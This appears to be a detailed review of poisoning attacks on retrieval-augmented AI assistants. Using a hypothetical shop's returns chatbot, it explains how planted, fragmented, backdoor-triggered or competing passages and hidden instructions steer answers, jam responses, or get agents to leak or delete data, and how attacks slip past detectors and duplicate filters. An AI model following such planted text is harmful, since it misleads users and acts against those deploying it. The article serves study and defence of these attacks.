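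In the same study, a detector based on a language model caught 95% of the explicit orders, which cut their success to 6%, but it caught only 10% of the CorruptRAG texts. In the CorruptRAG test it also flagged 20% of the harmless cases, twice the rate for the poisoned texts. The detector was built to find prompt injections, but a claim about which source is out of date isn't an order, and legitimate documents often contain such claims.

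Human reviewers have similar difficulty with fluent text. Qian's attack adapts a genuine passage on the right topic and adds a false claim in the same style. In a small study of 150 judgements, reviewers thought 78% of its passages likely to survive a review, against 12% of the gibberish passages made by Zhong and colleagues' method. In a larger evaluation, people found Qian's passages slightly more suspicious than honest ones, but the difference could have been chance. The passages reached the top ten for 84.6% of questions but, by GPT-4's judgement, changed the answer for only 57.5%.

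### Whole topics, trigger words and refusals

GASLITE targets a whole topic rather than a single question, so that a planted text ranks for many different questions about, say, the shop's running shoes. Qian compares it to search engine optimisation, the practice of writing web pages to rank highly in search results. It resembles Zhong and colleagues' attack but is limited to questions on one subject. GASLITE produces strong rankings and readable text, but Qian notes that it has no separate means of steering the reader's answer. A seller may not need one, since text praising a brand of shoe advertises it whenever the text is retrieved, even if the answer doesn't repeat the praise.

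In Phantom, a 2024 attack described by Zhang and colleagues, planted texts steer the model towards biased or harmful answers only when a query contains certain trigger words. A rival of one shoe brand could choose the brand's name as the trigger. Customers who mentioned the brand would get damaging answers, but staff who tested the assistant with general questions about shoes wouldn't see them. The trigger works through the planted text, so the attacker doesn't need a tampered retriever of the kind described earlier. Evaluators need to measure the success rate both with and without the trigger, because an attack that also worked without it would no longer be concealed.

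The remaining aim is to stop the system from answering. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) calls this jamming and calls the planted text a blocker document. To make the shop's assistant useless, a competitor could plant a passage falsely reporting that the returns policy has been withdrawn and that no return period currently applies. A cautious assistant might then decline to give a return period. The attacker doesn't need a plausible alternative answer, and staff may mistake the refusal for ordinary caution about a gap in the documents. A blocker that falsely reports the policy's withdrawal is false evidence, whereas one that tells the assistant not to answer is a prompt injection.

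### What chunking and reranking change

Nie and colleagues found that adding chunking and reranking lowered the success rates of other attacks as well as PoisonedRAG. They also tested RAG Paradox, which needs no access to the system's components, and Joint-GCG, which tunes a text against the retriever and the reader together. The table gives success rates on Natural Questions. CRCP is their own attack.

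| Attack | GPT-4o, retriever only | GPT-4o, with chunking and reranking | Qwen3-Max, retriever only | Qwen3-Max, with chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.20% | 13.25% | 85.67% | 12.33% |
| RAG Paradox | 90.17% | 15.13% | 91.77% | 23.04% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.33% | 32.16% | 91.68% | 31.82% |
| CRCP | 92.81% | 92.19% | 95.74% | 94.07% |

To isolate chunking, the team measured how much of a document's similarity to the question survives in its best chunk. For a planted document $D$ split into chunks $c$, they define the signal retention rate as

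$$\text{SRR}=\frac{\max_{c} s(q,c)}{s(q,D)}.$$

With chunks of 128 characters, the median retention rate was 0.319 for PoisonedRAG, 0.343 for RAG Paradox and 0.297 for Joint-GCG. CRCP had a median of 0.807, because it puts a complete false answer in each chunk. The team estimates that a chunk needs a rate of about 0.70 to get through reranking. If the shop's false post scored 0.80 as a whole, a rate of 0.319 would leave its best chunk at about 0.26, far below the entry threshold of 0.71.

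However, the fall from 88% to 13% is hard to reconcile with the original attack. A PoisonedRAG text consists of a question and about 30 words, roughly 200 to 250 characters in all, so a 512-character chunk would hold all of it and its retention rate would be 1. Yet Nie and colleagues' figures imply a median retention rate of only about 0.7 for PoisonedRAG at that chunk size. The documents they tested were presumably longer than the originals. Chunking wouldn't do the same damage to a short forum post, which fits the much smaller drop in Li and colleagues' tests.

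The paper's scoring also calls for caution. For GPT-4o with a retriever alone, it reports correct answers on 32.60% of questions under PoisonedRAG and attack success on 88.20%. If both figures cover the same questions, at least a fifth of the answers counted as both correct and successful attacks. The discussion of CRCP's components also doesn't match the results table. It describes the reranking component as the most important, but removing that component lowered attack success to 55.8%, while removing the one that keeps each chunk coherent lowered it to 43.4%. The broad finding that older attacks depend on a simple pipeline is believable, since all three lost most of their success on three datasets and with six readers, but the exact size of the drop is much less certain.

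### When the reader knows better

Knowing the answer from training sometimes protects a model. In an example from Zou and colleagues, GPT-3.5 correctly named the CH3COO⁻ ion "acetate ion" even though all the retrieved texts gave the false answer "sulfate ion". But the planted text also mentioned that the ion is usually called the acetate ion, so the correct answer can't be credited to training alone. In another example, a planted text set its false claim about *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe. GPT-4 repeated the claim with that qualification and added that in reality Andrew Lloyd Webber wrote the music, but the string search still counted the response as a successful attack.

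Both planted texts were clumsy, and the second failed because it contained a statement that it was fiction. A model can more easily resist a false passage if it has learned the correct fact well and the passage contains a reason for doubt. Zou and colleagues' prompt left little room for such resistance, because it told the model to answer from the supplied passages and to say "I don't know" if they didn't contain the answer. The success rates are therefore for a model told to trust its sources, as many company assistants are, and might be lower for one free to disagree.

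In Nie and colleagues' simple pipeline, PoisonedRAG succeeded almost as often with newer readers as with GPT-4o. It succeeded for 86.76% of questions with DeepSeek-R1 and 85.67% with Qwen3-Max, compared with 88.20% with GPT-4o. Those two newer models date from 2025 and are no longer among the strongest. Qian's paper, which appeared in August 2026, tested even older readers, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. These results don't establish how often the leading models of late 2026 would accept a single false passage.

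Better models should catch more falsehoods about well-known facts, but they can't be expected to have learned the shop's returns period in training. If the shop changes the period next month, the assistant should trust the new page over anything it remembers. Only the other passages can therefore contradict the forum post, and on the general question there are four of them. On a thinly covered question, such as the one about engraved gifts, there may be only one passage on each side. A newer model has no better grounds for choosing between them unless the prompt shows which came from the shop and which from the forum.

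## What does an attacker gain when several planted documents are retrieved together?

Suppose the customer with the year-old shoes writes three forum posts instead of one. Each gives 365 days as the return period, in different words, and they score 0.85, 0.83 and 0.80 against the question "How long do I have to return a product?" The honest passages still score 0.82, 0.79, 0.76, 0.74 and 0.71, so the reader receives these five:

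| Slot | Score | Return period given |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 365 days |
| 2 | 0.83 | 365 days |
| 3 | 0.82 | 30 days |
| 4 | 0.80 | 365 days |
| 5 | 0.79 | 30 days |

With a single post, four passages out of five gave the right period. Now only two do.

### A tiny share of the corpus, most of the context

Planted passages hold three slots, so the poison occupancy $m_k(q)$ is 3. Li and colleagues also use the share of the context that this represents,

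$$\rho_k(q)=\frac{m_k(q)}{k},$$

which here is 0.6. They speak of a retrieved majority when $m_k(q)>\lfloor k/2\rfloor$, so the attacker needs three slots out of five or six out of ten.

If the shop's corpus holds 100,000 passages, the three posts make up 0.003% of it but 60% of what the model reads. The two shares differ so much because $k$ stays at five however large the corpus grows. An employee who read a few hundred passages at random would almost certainly miss the posts, yet anyone who asked the question would get an answer based mostly on them.

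Experiments with much larger corpora show the same thing. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Doubt*, planted five passages per question in Wikipedia collections of 2.7 and 5.2 million passages. Five passages are about 0.0002% of the smaller collection. With the Contriever retriever, 85.9% of the planted passages reached the top five for their question, filling about 4.3 of the five slots on average. With DPR, 42.6% did, filling about 2.1 slots, so the choice of retriever can decide whether the attacker gets a majority. In a test by Pathak and Sharma on an index of 100,000, ten planted documents took all ten slots, although each had passed a check that examined documents one at a time.

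### Three ways for documents to work together

Reinforcing documents repeat one claim in different words, as the three forum posts do. Any one of them might mislead the model, and the others make the claim seem better supported.

When an attacker gives the planted documents different roles, most of them support the false claim, while another casts doubt on the evidence for the true one.

Complementary documents each contain part of an instruction or argument. One part alone has little or no effect, because the instruction or argument is complete only when the model combines the parts.

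Only complementary documents fully meet the definition of coordinated retrieval, since they have no effect unless the retriever returns all the parts. The other two forms meet it to varying degrees. If $A(m)$ is the attack success rate with $m$ planted passages in the context, then $A(m)-A(1)$ is the attacker's gain from having more than one. That gain can be small, so planting several documents doesn't by itself make an attack coordinated.

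Planting more documents also makes it more likely that at least one is retrieved. Suppose each of three documents has a 60% chance of reaching the top five. If the chances were independent, the probability that at least one gets there would be $1-0.4^3\approx94\%$, but the probability that all three do would be only $0.6^3\approx22\%$. Extra documents therefore help an attacker whose documents reinforce each other, because one is enough, while each extra document lowers the chance of success when the documents are complementary and all of them must be retrieved.

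### What each extra passage adds

Li and colleagues measured both occupancy and its effect. For each question from Natural Questions, a language model wrote three encyclopedia-style passages that supported the same false answer in different words. With $k=5$, at least one of the three reached the reader for 94.1% of questions, and all three did for 52.9%. The first figure nearly matches the 60% example, but the second is more than twice the 22% that independence would predict. Planted passages therefore tend to be retrieved together, probably because all three can enter the top five more easily when a question has few good legitimate passages.

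The same tendency makes it hard to measure the effect of occupancy. If answers are wrong more often when three planted passages are present, the cause may be those passages or honest evidence that was already weak on those questions. The team therefore kept the question and the honest evidence the same and changed only the number of planted passages.

| Planted passages in the context, $m$ | ASR | Gain from the last passage |
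|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | |
| 1 | 48.4% | 42.0 points |
| 2 | 54.3% | 5.9 points |
| 3 | 57.8% | 3.5 points |

The first planted passage accounts for about four-fifths of the total increase. There is no distinct jump at the third, which would give planted passages a majority of the five, so the reader, Qwen2.5-7B, evidently doesn't follow the majority. For the shop, a single forum post is already a serious problem, and preventing planted majorities would leave most of that problem in place.

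These figures show what repetition adds when the honest evidence stays the same, but not what happens when planted passages push honest ones out. In Zou and colleagues' test, planted texts did replace honest ones, and success rose from 48% with one planted text among five to 100% with five. The two sets of results don't form a single curve because the readers and texts differed, but they suggest that an attacker gains more by removing the last honest passage than by reaching a majority.

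The sample may also lean towards questions that are easy to attack. Each run used about 510 to 530 of its 1,000 questions, close to the number for which all three planted passages had reached the top five. If these are the same questions, the planted passages faced weaker competition from genuine passages than they would on an average question.

The 94.1% and 52.9% figures are high partly because the planted passages skipped the keyword search. The system first used BM25 keyword search to pick 50 candidates from the corpus, and Contriever then chose the top five. Li and colleagues added their passages directly to the pool of 50. When the passages had to compete in the corpus instead, exposure fell by less than a fifth, but the share of questions with a planted majority fell from 52.9% to 19.9%. The passages that were retrieved were still nearly as effective, as one would expect if the first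 passage matters most.

Extra planted passages help the attacker far more when the system relies on agreement among passages. Against defences that answer from each passage separately and then take the most common answer, the attack success rate rose from 22.8% with one retrieved planted passage to 59.1% with three.

### The same claim in different words

An attacker who wants several reinforcing documents could simply post the same text six times. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, compared this with six differently worded passages. ("Sybil" is a security term for one party posing as many.) They also sorted the answers more finely than most studies do, into four outcomes:

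- a correct answer
- a hijack, in which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer
- an abstention, in which it declines to answer
- drift, in which it gives some other answer that is neither correct nor the attacker's

Suppose three customers ask the shop's assistant about returns after the attack. It tells the first "365 days", the second that it doesn't know, and the third "14 days". All three get a bad answer, but ASR counts only the first.

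The researchers filled the ten slots themselves to see how the reader handles conflicting evidence, a setup they call forced exposure. They used six planted passages, two passages that supported the correct answer, and two fillers. The table gives results for one reader, Qwen2.5-72B. The first three rows cover 2,982 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and the last two cover a 500-question subset.

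| Planted passages | Correct | Hijack | Abstention | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1.2% | 20.4% | 31.7% |
| Varied wording, ordinary ranking | 34.9% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 33.2% |
| Varied wording, forced exposure | 18.9% | 21.2% | 36.0% | 23.8% |
| Near-identical copies, forced exposure (subset) | 16.4% | 4.0% | 38.2% | 41.4% |
| Varied wording, forced exposure (subset) | 19.2% | 22.8% | 30.8% | 27.2% |

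In the last two rows, six near-identical copies hijacked 4.0% of answers, and six varied passages hijacked 22.8%. ASR understates the harm from the copies, which left slightly fewer correct answers than the varied passages did. A competitor who only wanted to make the shop's assistant useless could have used either.

Six copies with the same false answer hijacked only 4.0% of answers, which is odd because a single false passage hijacked about half in other studies. Lee and Kim count a hijack only when the extracted answer matches the target exactly, and their prompt includes an example in which the right response is "Unknown". Both choices lower hijack rates in general, which accounts for part of the difference from other studies. But they can't explain the gap between copies and varied passages, because they apply equally to both.

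Another possible explanation for the high drift rate among copies is that some passages didn't match the recorded target. The researchers had earlier had to change the recorded target in about a third of their groups because the passages mostly supported a different answer. If a text with that fault got into the test, all six copies would repeat it and the result would count as drift, whereas a varied group might still contain some passages supporting the right target. Nothing in the published results confirms this explanation. The comparison also used only one reader and one mix of passages. It is reasonable to conclude that varied wording helps the attacker, but the fivefold difference shouldn't be taken as typical.

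Varied wording also helps planted passages evade duplicate detection, which is a more certain advantage. A filter that flagged passages sharing at least 60% of their distinct words caught every group of copies and none of the varied groups.

In the larger ordinary-ranking sample, an average of 3.75 of the six planted passages reached this reader's top ten. In the larger forced-exposure sample, where the reader received all six, hijacks were less than four points higher, but abstentions more than doubled and correct answers fell by almost half. The number of honest passages also changed, so the extra planted passages may not explain the whole difference. Still, Li and colleagues found a similar pattern. Beyond a certain point, more planted passages seem to make the reader less likely to answer correctly without making it much more likely to give the attacker's answer.

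Rates of abstention and drift need to be compared with their rates without an attack. Lee and Kim stress that the two together made up 47% to 66% of answers under ordinary ranking, and that ASR and accuracy do not measure them. However, for every reader and retriever they tested, the total was higher with no planted passages. For Qwen2.5-72B it was 52.1% without the attack and 47.4% with it. The attack apparently led the reader to answer some questions on which it would otherwise have abstained.

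It is fairer to measure the attack on questions the reader model had answered correctly before. Under forced exposure, Qwen2.5-72B still answered 30.4% of these correctly, gave the attacker's answer to 26.2%, abstained on 31.4% and drifted on 12.0%. Counting only hijacks would therefore miss more than half of the answers the attack spoiled.

### Different reasons or just different words?

The six varied passages were rewordings of much the same material. With more effort, an attacker could give each passage different evidence for the false claim. One forum post might cite a receipt, another a conversation with staff and a third an old newsletter.

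*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) compared documents that give distinct evidence with documents that reword the same evidence, using yes-or-no questions. With only one or two documents, distinct evidence was necessary to start changing a model's answer. With more documents, rewordings worked better. For one Gemini 2.5 model, rewordings reversed 75.6% of answers, against 63.7% for distinct evidence. The models gave a fourth rewording more weight than a fourth independent reason, whereas a careful person would give it less.

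Li and colleagues got a different result with three passages. When each gave different support for the same false answer, success against an undefended reader rose from 55.8% to 67.8%. The results may differ because of the other passages present. In the comparison of rewordings with distinct evidence, every document contradicted the model's initial belief, while the reader in Li and colleagues' test also received honest passages. Three documents are also close to the range in which distinct evidence works better in both studies. For an attacker with a few forum posts, giving a different reason in each is probably worth the effort.

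Repetition can also outweigh a source's reputation. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models conflicting claims from government sources, which the models usually favored most, and social media, which they favored least. When two social media sources agreed against one government source, every model tested favored the social media claim. Prompting the models to consider credibility and repetition reduced this effect but didn't restore their original order of preference.

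This matters most for the question about engraved gifts, on which the shop has only one good page. A label marking that page as official might outweigh one forum post, but a second post agreeing with the first could cancel that advantage. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the second passage added only about six points. The two results are compatible because the passages in those tests all looked like encyclopedia entries and the reader had no better source to prefer.

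An attacker can also imitate agreement among several sources within one document. *ToxicRAG* does this with a single passage that reports a consensus among several authorities. For example, a forum post might falsely state that two shop managers and the manufacturer have all confirmed 365 days. Only one planted document has to reach the reader, so $m$ is 1 and this isn't coordinated retrieval.

### Support for the lie, doubt about the truth

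The two honest passages in the shop's top five still give 30 days, no matter how many posts give 365, and none of those posts explains why the honest passages might be wrong. Chen and colleagues therefore use one of five planted passages for a different purpose.

The other four support the false answer, each with its own document style and framing. The fifth raises a problem with the evidence for the correct answer, such as a narrow scope or an uncertain origin, and then reports a later check that supports the false answer. In the shop's case, it might say that the returns page was written for the old website and that staff have since confirmed a one-year return period. Unlike a CorruptRAG text, it doesn't mention the shop's actual 30-day period. Leaving that out makes the model less likely to repeat it, which matters because the study counts a success only when the response contains the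 false answer and not the true one.

During construction, a separate language model also checks that each of the five passages leads to the false answer on its own. The attack can therefore still work if the retriever returns only some of them, and it depends less on coordination than its design might suggest.

The team measured the doubting passage's effect by comparing sets that contained such a passage against sets of the same size in which every passage supported the false answer. The averages below cover two datasets, three readers, two levels of access to the retriever, and nine systems, eight of which had a defence.

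| Passages planted per question | All supporting | One doubting, the rest supporting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.5% | 52.8% | 7.2 points |
| 3 | 51.7% | 58.8% | 7.1 points |
| 4 | 53.9% | 60.4% | 6.4 points |
| 5 | 57.4% | 64.7% | 7.3 points |

The differences were calculated from unrounded figures. Two passages with divided roles did nearly as well as four that all supported the claim, so dividing the roles can let an attacker plant fewer passages.

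The reason for the gain is less clear. It was almost the same with two planted passages as with five, although the doubting passage should help more with two if it works by discrediting honest evidence. With two, at least three of the five slots hold other text, whereas five planted passages usually take most of the slots and leave much less to discredit. Part of the gain may come from the doubting passage being unlike the others, which could help it get past defences that look for similar passages. The comparison can't settle this, because the researchers rebuilt the whole set of passages for each condition.

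On systems with no defence, the complete attack did about as well as PoisonedRAG. With no access to the retriever, its average success rate was 90.7% on HotpotQA, compared with 90.0% for PoisonedRAG, and 87.7% on Natural Questions, compared with 89.7%. There was little room for improvement because five PoisonedRAG texts already fill most of the context. But against two defences that remove clusters of similar passages, the complete attack averaged between 26% and 29% on HotpotQA, compared with about 2% for PoisonedRAG. Varied support and divided roles therefore mainly help against defences that compare passages with each other.

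### Arguments in pieces

A reviewer who knew the right return period could object to any of the reinforcing passages or the passages with divided roles, because each contains the false answer. No single complementary passage contains it, so the reviewer would have no false return period to object to.

Suppose one forum post says that the shop classes its running shoes as trial goods, and another says that trial goods can be returned within 365 days. Neither post gives a return period for running shoes, but a model asked how long a customer has to return them can combine the two posts and answer "365 days".

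The attack in *InceptionRAG* (2026) splits a false argument into a chain of passages that look harmless separately, and the language model completes the argument when it receives them together. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time across three datasets and three language models. *InceptionRAG* also argues that better reasoning makes models more vulnerable, because a model that can't connect the passages never reaches the false conclusion. That is plausible for this kind of attack, although a model that reasons better might also notice that a crucial passage has no reliable source.

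Splitting an argument across documents makes retrieval harder. The post about trial goods doesn't mention running shoes, so it may score poorly against a question about them. The attacker can add the missing words, but that makes the post more complete and more suspicious on its own. Reinforcing documents don't face this trade-off, since each can match the question closely.

The pieces don't even have to be false. *Lying with Truths* (2026) studies groups of agents that persuade another agent using only true statements. Its definition has two parts. Each fragment $e_i$ must be consistent with the facts, and the whole set $\mathcal{E}$ must make a fabricated hypothesis $H_f$ seem more likely than the real one, $H_r$:

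$$P(H_f\mid\mathcal{E})>P(H_r\mid\mathcal{E}).$$

One true forum post might describe a refund for shoes after eleven months without mentioning that the sole had come off. Another might correctly state that the returns form has no box for the date of purchase. A reader could infer from both that the shop accepts returns for about a year, yet fact-checking each post would reveal no errors.

The victims in that study read an open channel, such as a social feed, where the attackers choose what to post and in what order. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports the same effect and finds that many unsupported conclusions survive both a majority vote and review by another model. Someone posting on the shop's forum has less control, because the retriever selects which fragments the reader gets and usually sets their order, and it may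 place honest passages between them. Neither study shows that the method would work as well through a corpus.

### Instructions in pieces

An attacker can split an instruction in the same way. Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Divide and Inject* on agents that work with email, the code-hosting site GitHub and the workplace chat service Slack. They split each malicious instruction into two fragments and added a cue telling the agent to combine them. None of the three contained the full instruction. A search program then revised the wording after trial runs on the target agent.

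Seven models were each tested on 81 combinations of an ordinary task and an attack, such as leaking or deleting data. The fragmented instructions succeeded in 61.4% of cases on average, compared with 32.8% for an explicit instruction improved by the same kind of search.

That comparison changes both the form of the instruction and its surroundings, because long filler text surrounded the fragments but not the explicit instruction. Lee and colleagues tested these separately on the four models that had shown the largest gains. With filler in both cases, fragments succeeded 75.3% of the time and explicit instructions 25.3%. Without filler, fragments never succeeded, while explicit instructions succeeded 29.3% of the time. Fragmentation therefore helped only with filler. Its success also depended on the search, since an earlier fragmentation method that didn't adapt to the target succeeded 5.1%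 of the time.

The team also removed parts of attacks that had worked. The cue alone never succeeded, and the cue with one fragment succeeded between 0% and 29.3% of the time, depending on the model, the application and the fragment. The agents mostly needed both fragments, although some fragments evidently contained enough information to act on.

In the main experiment, however, both fragments were in the same piece of retrieved content, so the 61.4% applies to splitting an instruction within one document, not to coordinated retrieval. A further test is closer to coordinated retrieval because it placed the fragments in separate tool outputs, each from a different action by the agent.

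| Model | Explicit instruction | Fragments in the same content | Fragments in separate tool outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.8% | 58.0% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9% | 65.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1.2% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 9.9% | 71.6% | 3.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 54.3% | 61.7% | 85.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 37.0% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 23.5% | 72.8% | 33.3% |
| Average | 32.8% | 61.4% | 40.7% |

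The attack still worked on most models, but its average advantage over an explicit instruction shrank from about 29 points to 8. With more filler, the average for separate outputs rose to 47.6%. Results varied widely between models. Qwen-3.6-27B almost stopped combining the fragments once they were separated, while Ministral-3-14B followed them more often than before.

Even these figures overstate how well the separated version works on its own, because Lee and colleagues repeated each fragment several times and added an opening text that encouraged the agent to remember related information. They did not test a single document with the same help, so it is unclear how much the separation itself reduced the attack's success. The test does show that some agents can assemble an instruction from pieces they read at different times.

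GPT-5.6-Luna, the newest of the three OpenAI models, was by far the most resistant. This need not contradict the claim in *InceptionRAG* that stronger models are more vulnerable, because the attacks exploit different behaviors. A developer can train a model not to follow instructions in retrieved text, including instructions it has pieced together. It is much harder to train a model not to draw conclusions from several documents, because users want it to do that.

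None of these tests measured whether a ranked search would return both fragments for the same question. On the shop's forum, each half of the attacker's instruction would need enough text about returns to score above the retrieval threshold, and both posts would have to be among the five retrieved for the same customer. If only one were retrieved, the assistant would usually have no complete instruction to follow.

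## What happens when several attackers want the same retrieval slots?

The customer with the year-old shoes may not be the only person planting passages. Suppose a competing shop wants buyers to believe that this one accepts no returns. It plants three passages saying so, which score 0.88, 0.86 and 0.84 against the question "How long do I have to return a product?" The reader now receives these five:

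| Slot | Score | Planted by | Return period given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | Competing shop | No returns |
| 2 | 0.86 | Competing shop | No returns |
| 3 | 0.85 | Customer | 365 days |
| 4 | 0.84 | Competing shop | No returns |
| 5 | 0.83 | Customer | 365 days |

The best honest passage scores 0.82 and misses the top five. Before the competing shop joined in, the customer's posts held three slots and honest passages held two. The competing shop took one slot from the customer and both slots from the honest passages.

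If attacker $i$ holds $m_k^{(i)}(q)$ slots and honest passages hold $h_k(q)$, then

$$h_k(q)+\sum_i m_k^{(i)}(q)=k.$$

Since $k$ is fixed, nobody can gain a slot unless somebody else loses one. Honest documents are part of the same contest.

Competition is a setting for attacks rather than a technique, so each rival can use any of the methods in the earlier sections. But the rivals' aims must conflict. If two competing shops both planted passages saying "no returns", the passages would reinforce each other, even if neither shop knew about the other.

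### Seven methods, one question

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran seven attack methods against each other in *PoisonArena*, a benchmark presented at the KDD 2026 data-mining conference. Two were versions of PoisonedRAG, one with white-box and one with black-box access to the retriever. CorpusPoison was Zhong and colleagues' method with a false answer attached. The others were GASLITE, AdvDecoding (which produces readable text), ContentPoison (which is designed to make changes that people won't notice) and GARAG (which introduces small errors such as typos into existing documents).

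The researchers drew 100 questions each from Natural Questions and MS MARCO, leaving out questions with few plausible answers, such as yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o wrote eight wrong answers to each question, and the researchers checked that these were about equally believable. In each contest, every attacker promoted a different wrong answer, and the researchers rotated the answers among the methods. Each attacker planted five passages without knowing what the others had planted, and could not edit or delete honest passages. The retriever, Contriever, returned five passages.

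The researchers first tested each attack method alone, then ran contests with two, three or four attackers, followed by random rounds with two to seven. The table gives the results on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B as reader. The last column is a measure of competitive strength, explained below.

| Method | ASR alone | ASR in random rounds | Share of slots alone | Share of slots in random rounds | Coefficient $\theta$ |
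|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87.2% | 57.7% | 100% | 99.6% | 1.6907 |
| PoisonedRAG (white-box) | 84.2% | 12.3% | 97.8% | 17.7% | 0.1126 |
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 73.8% | 7.6% | 97.4% | 10.3% | −0.2269 |
| AdvDecoding | 49.0% | 10.6% | 98.9% | 16.0% | −0.1391 |
| CorpusPoison | 41.4% | 6.2% | 85.2% | 27.6% | −0.3502 |
| ContentPoison | 36.0% | 0.8% | 45.0% | 0.8% | −0.5301 |
| GARAG | 7.0% | 0.6% | 63.2% | 1.5% | −0.5570 |

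White-box PoisonedRAG was almost as successful as GASLITE when each attacked alone, but far less successful in the random rounds. One reason is that it often had to compete with GASLITE, which it almost never beat. If every group size from two to seven was equally likely, PoisonedRAG met GASLITE in about 69% of its rounds. Its 12.3% success rate in the random rounds would then correspond to winning about 40% of the rounds without GASLITE. That is still less than half its solo rate, so competition with GASLITE would explain only part of the drop.

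The results for the weakest methods should be treated with some caution. Chen and colleagues had to adapt CorpusPoison, ContentPoison and GARAG because the original versions didn't promote a chosen false answer in this setting. ContentPoison also required so much computation that they tested it on only 20 questions.

### From contests to a rating

To rate the methods, the team used the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for turning the results of paired contests into a ranking. Each attacker $A_i$ gets a coefficient $\theta_i$, and the probability that it beats $A_j$ is

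$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}.$$

The probability that one attacker beats another depends only on the difference between their coefficients, and it is one half when the coefficients are equal. After every random round, a program raises the winners' coefficients and lowers the losers', with larger changes for more surprising results.

For GASLITE against white-box PoisonedRAG, the difference is $1.6907-0.1126=1.5781$, so

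$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.5781}}\approx0.83.$$

For AdvDecoding against black-box PoisonedRAG, the difference is $-0.1391-(-0.2269)=0.0878$, which gives

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.0878}}\approx0.52.$$

AdvDecoding is therefore a slight favourite, although its success rate alone was almost 25 points lower.

In the two-attacker contests, GASLITE produced its chosen answer for about 87% of questions against white-box PoisonedRAG, which managed 0.05%. GASLITE therefore won more than 99% of the questions where either attack succeeded, so the estimated probability of 0.83 is far too low. The likely cause is that the program stops once the order of the methods has stayed the same for a set number of rounds, even if the coefficients are still moving apart. This rule could produce a sound ranking with inaccurate probabilities.

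The second prediction was more accurate. AdvDecoding succeeded for 39.3% of questions and black-box PoisonedRAG for 34.0%, so AdvDecoding had about 54% of their combined successes. But the result depended on the reader, and AdvDecoding lost 24.5% to 58.6% with Vicuna-7B, an older open model. It won with the three other readers in that test, though by just over a percentage point with one of them. The paper's claim that AdvDecoding "consistently gains the upper hand" is therefore too strong.

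### Why GASLITE has two scores

Chen and colleagues also write that GASLITE stays above 80% in all settings, which seems to contradict the 57.7% in the table. The 57.7% comes from the random rounds, while the claim of more than 80% comes from the contests with a fixed number of attackers. With two attackers and Llama 3 8B as the reader, GASLITE succeeded for 87% to 89% of questions, depending on its opponent.

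Having more opponents can't fully explain the difference. GASLITE held 99.6% of the slots in the random rounds, so its success rate should have stayed close to the 87% it achieved alone. The same gap appeared with DeepSeek-R1 as the reader, where GASLITE's success rate fell from 92.3% alone to 55.8% in random rounds even though it held 99.9% of the slots.

The paper doesn't reconcile the two sets of figures. The discrepancy may come from how the random rounds chose questions or counted wins, which could have lowered the other methods' scores too. GASLITE's fall from 87.2% to 57.7% is therefore poor evidence that competition weakened it. The evidence that competition weakened PoisonedRAG is much better, because its share of the slots fell along with its success rate.

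### What wins a contest

GASLITE's advantage over white-box PoisonedRAG comes almost entirely from retrieval. When the two methods competed for retrieval slots, GASLITE's passages took virtually all of them. But when researchers put one passage from each method directly into the retrieved results, GASLITE's passage succeeded 74.2% of the time and PoisonedRAG's 72.8%.

An attacker can hold more slots and still lose. Against black-box PoisonedRAG, CorpusPoison held about 3.7 of the five slots to PoisonedRAG's 1.3, but the reader gave PoisonedRAG's answer to 47.3% of questions and CorpusPoison's to 24.8%. As in Li and colleagues' experiment with repeated claims, the reader didn't simply follow the majority. In the shop's case, the customer's two posts could still beat the competitor's three if they were more convincing.

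When Chen and colleagues raised the number of passages per attacker from one to five, GASLITE's success rose and the other methods' success fell. Five retrieval slots can hold one passage from each of up to five attackers, but when each attacker plants five, the one with the highest-scoring passages can take every slot.

The wording of the question also mattered. In another test, the attackers prepared for five paraphrases of each question and were tested on five others. White-box PoisonedRAG succeeded 87.4% of the time when it was the only attacker, compared with 72.9% for the black-box version. In random rounds, the white-box version succeeded 7.3% of the time and the black-box version 12.4%. An attacker that knows more about the retriever can therefore do worse against competitors than one using a simpler method.

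Attackers who come later may be able to read what others have planted. ContentPoison succeeded for 10% of questions when it and CorpusPoison planted their passages at the same time. It never succeeded when it went first, but reached 40% when it went second and could respond to CorpusPoison's passages. These figures are rough because there were only 20 questions. Going second didn't help any attacker much against GASLITE, and it could take far more computing time. White-box PoisonedRAG needed about 4,155 seconds per question after GASLITE had planted its passages, compared with 265 seconds in an unpoisoned corpus.

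The broad pattern held when the retriever returned ten passages instead of five, and with GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash as readers. The researchers tested these three commercial models with passages they had made for an open model. Claude 4 Sonnet gave white-box PoisonedRAG's target answer 90.0% of the time when that attack ran alone and 16.0% of the time in random rounds. These three models are no longer the strongest available.

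### Sellers who attack each other

PoisonArena's attackers had no reason to hold back, but real sellers choose whether to attack, partly based on what their competitors do. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) studied this in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, using Microsoft's Bing Copilot and the search engine Perplexity. They made 50 web pages for fictitious cameras, books and news, and used indirect prompt injection in some of them, hiding instructions that told the model to favour the product on the page.

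Bing recommended a camera with such an instruction 2.5 times as often as a comparable camera without one. Before the attack it had always recommended both, so the attack worked by making Bing drop the competitor. The attack could also make up for a brand being unknown. When a fictitious camera was compared with real ones from companies such as Nikon and Fujifilm, Bing recommended it in 34.0% of trials without the attack and 59.4% with it. Bing recommended the real cameras in 57.9%.

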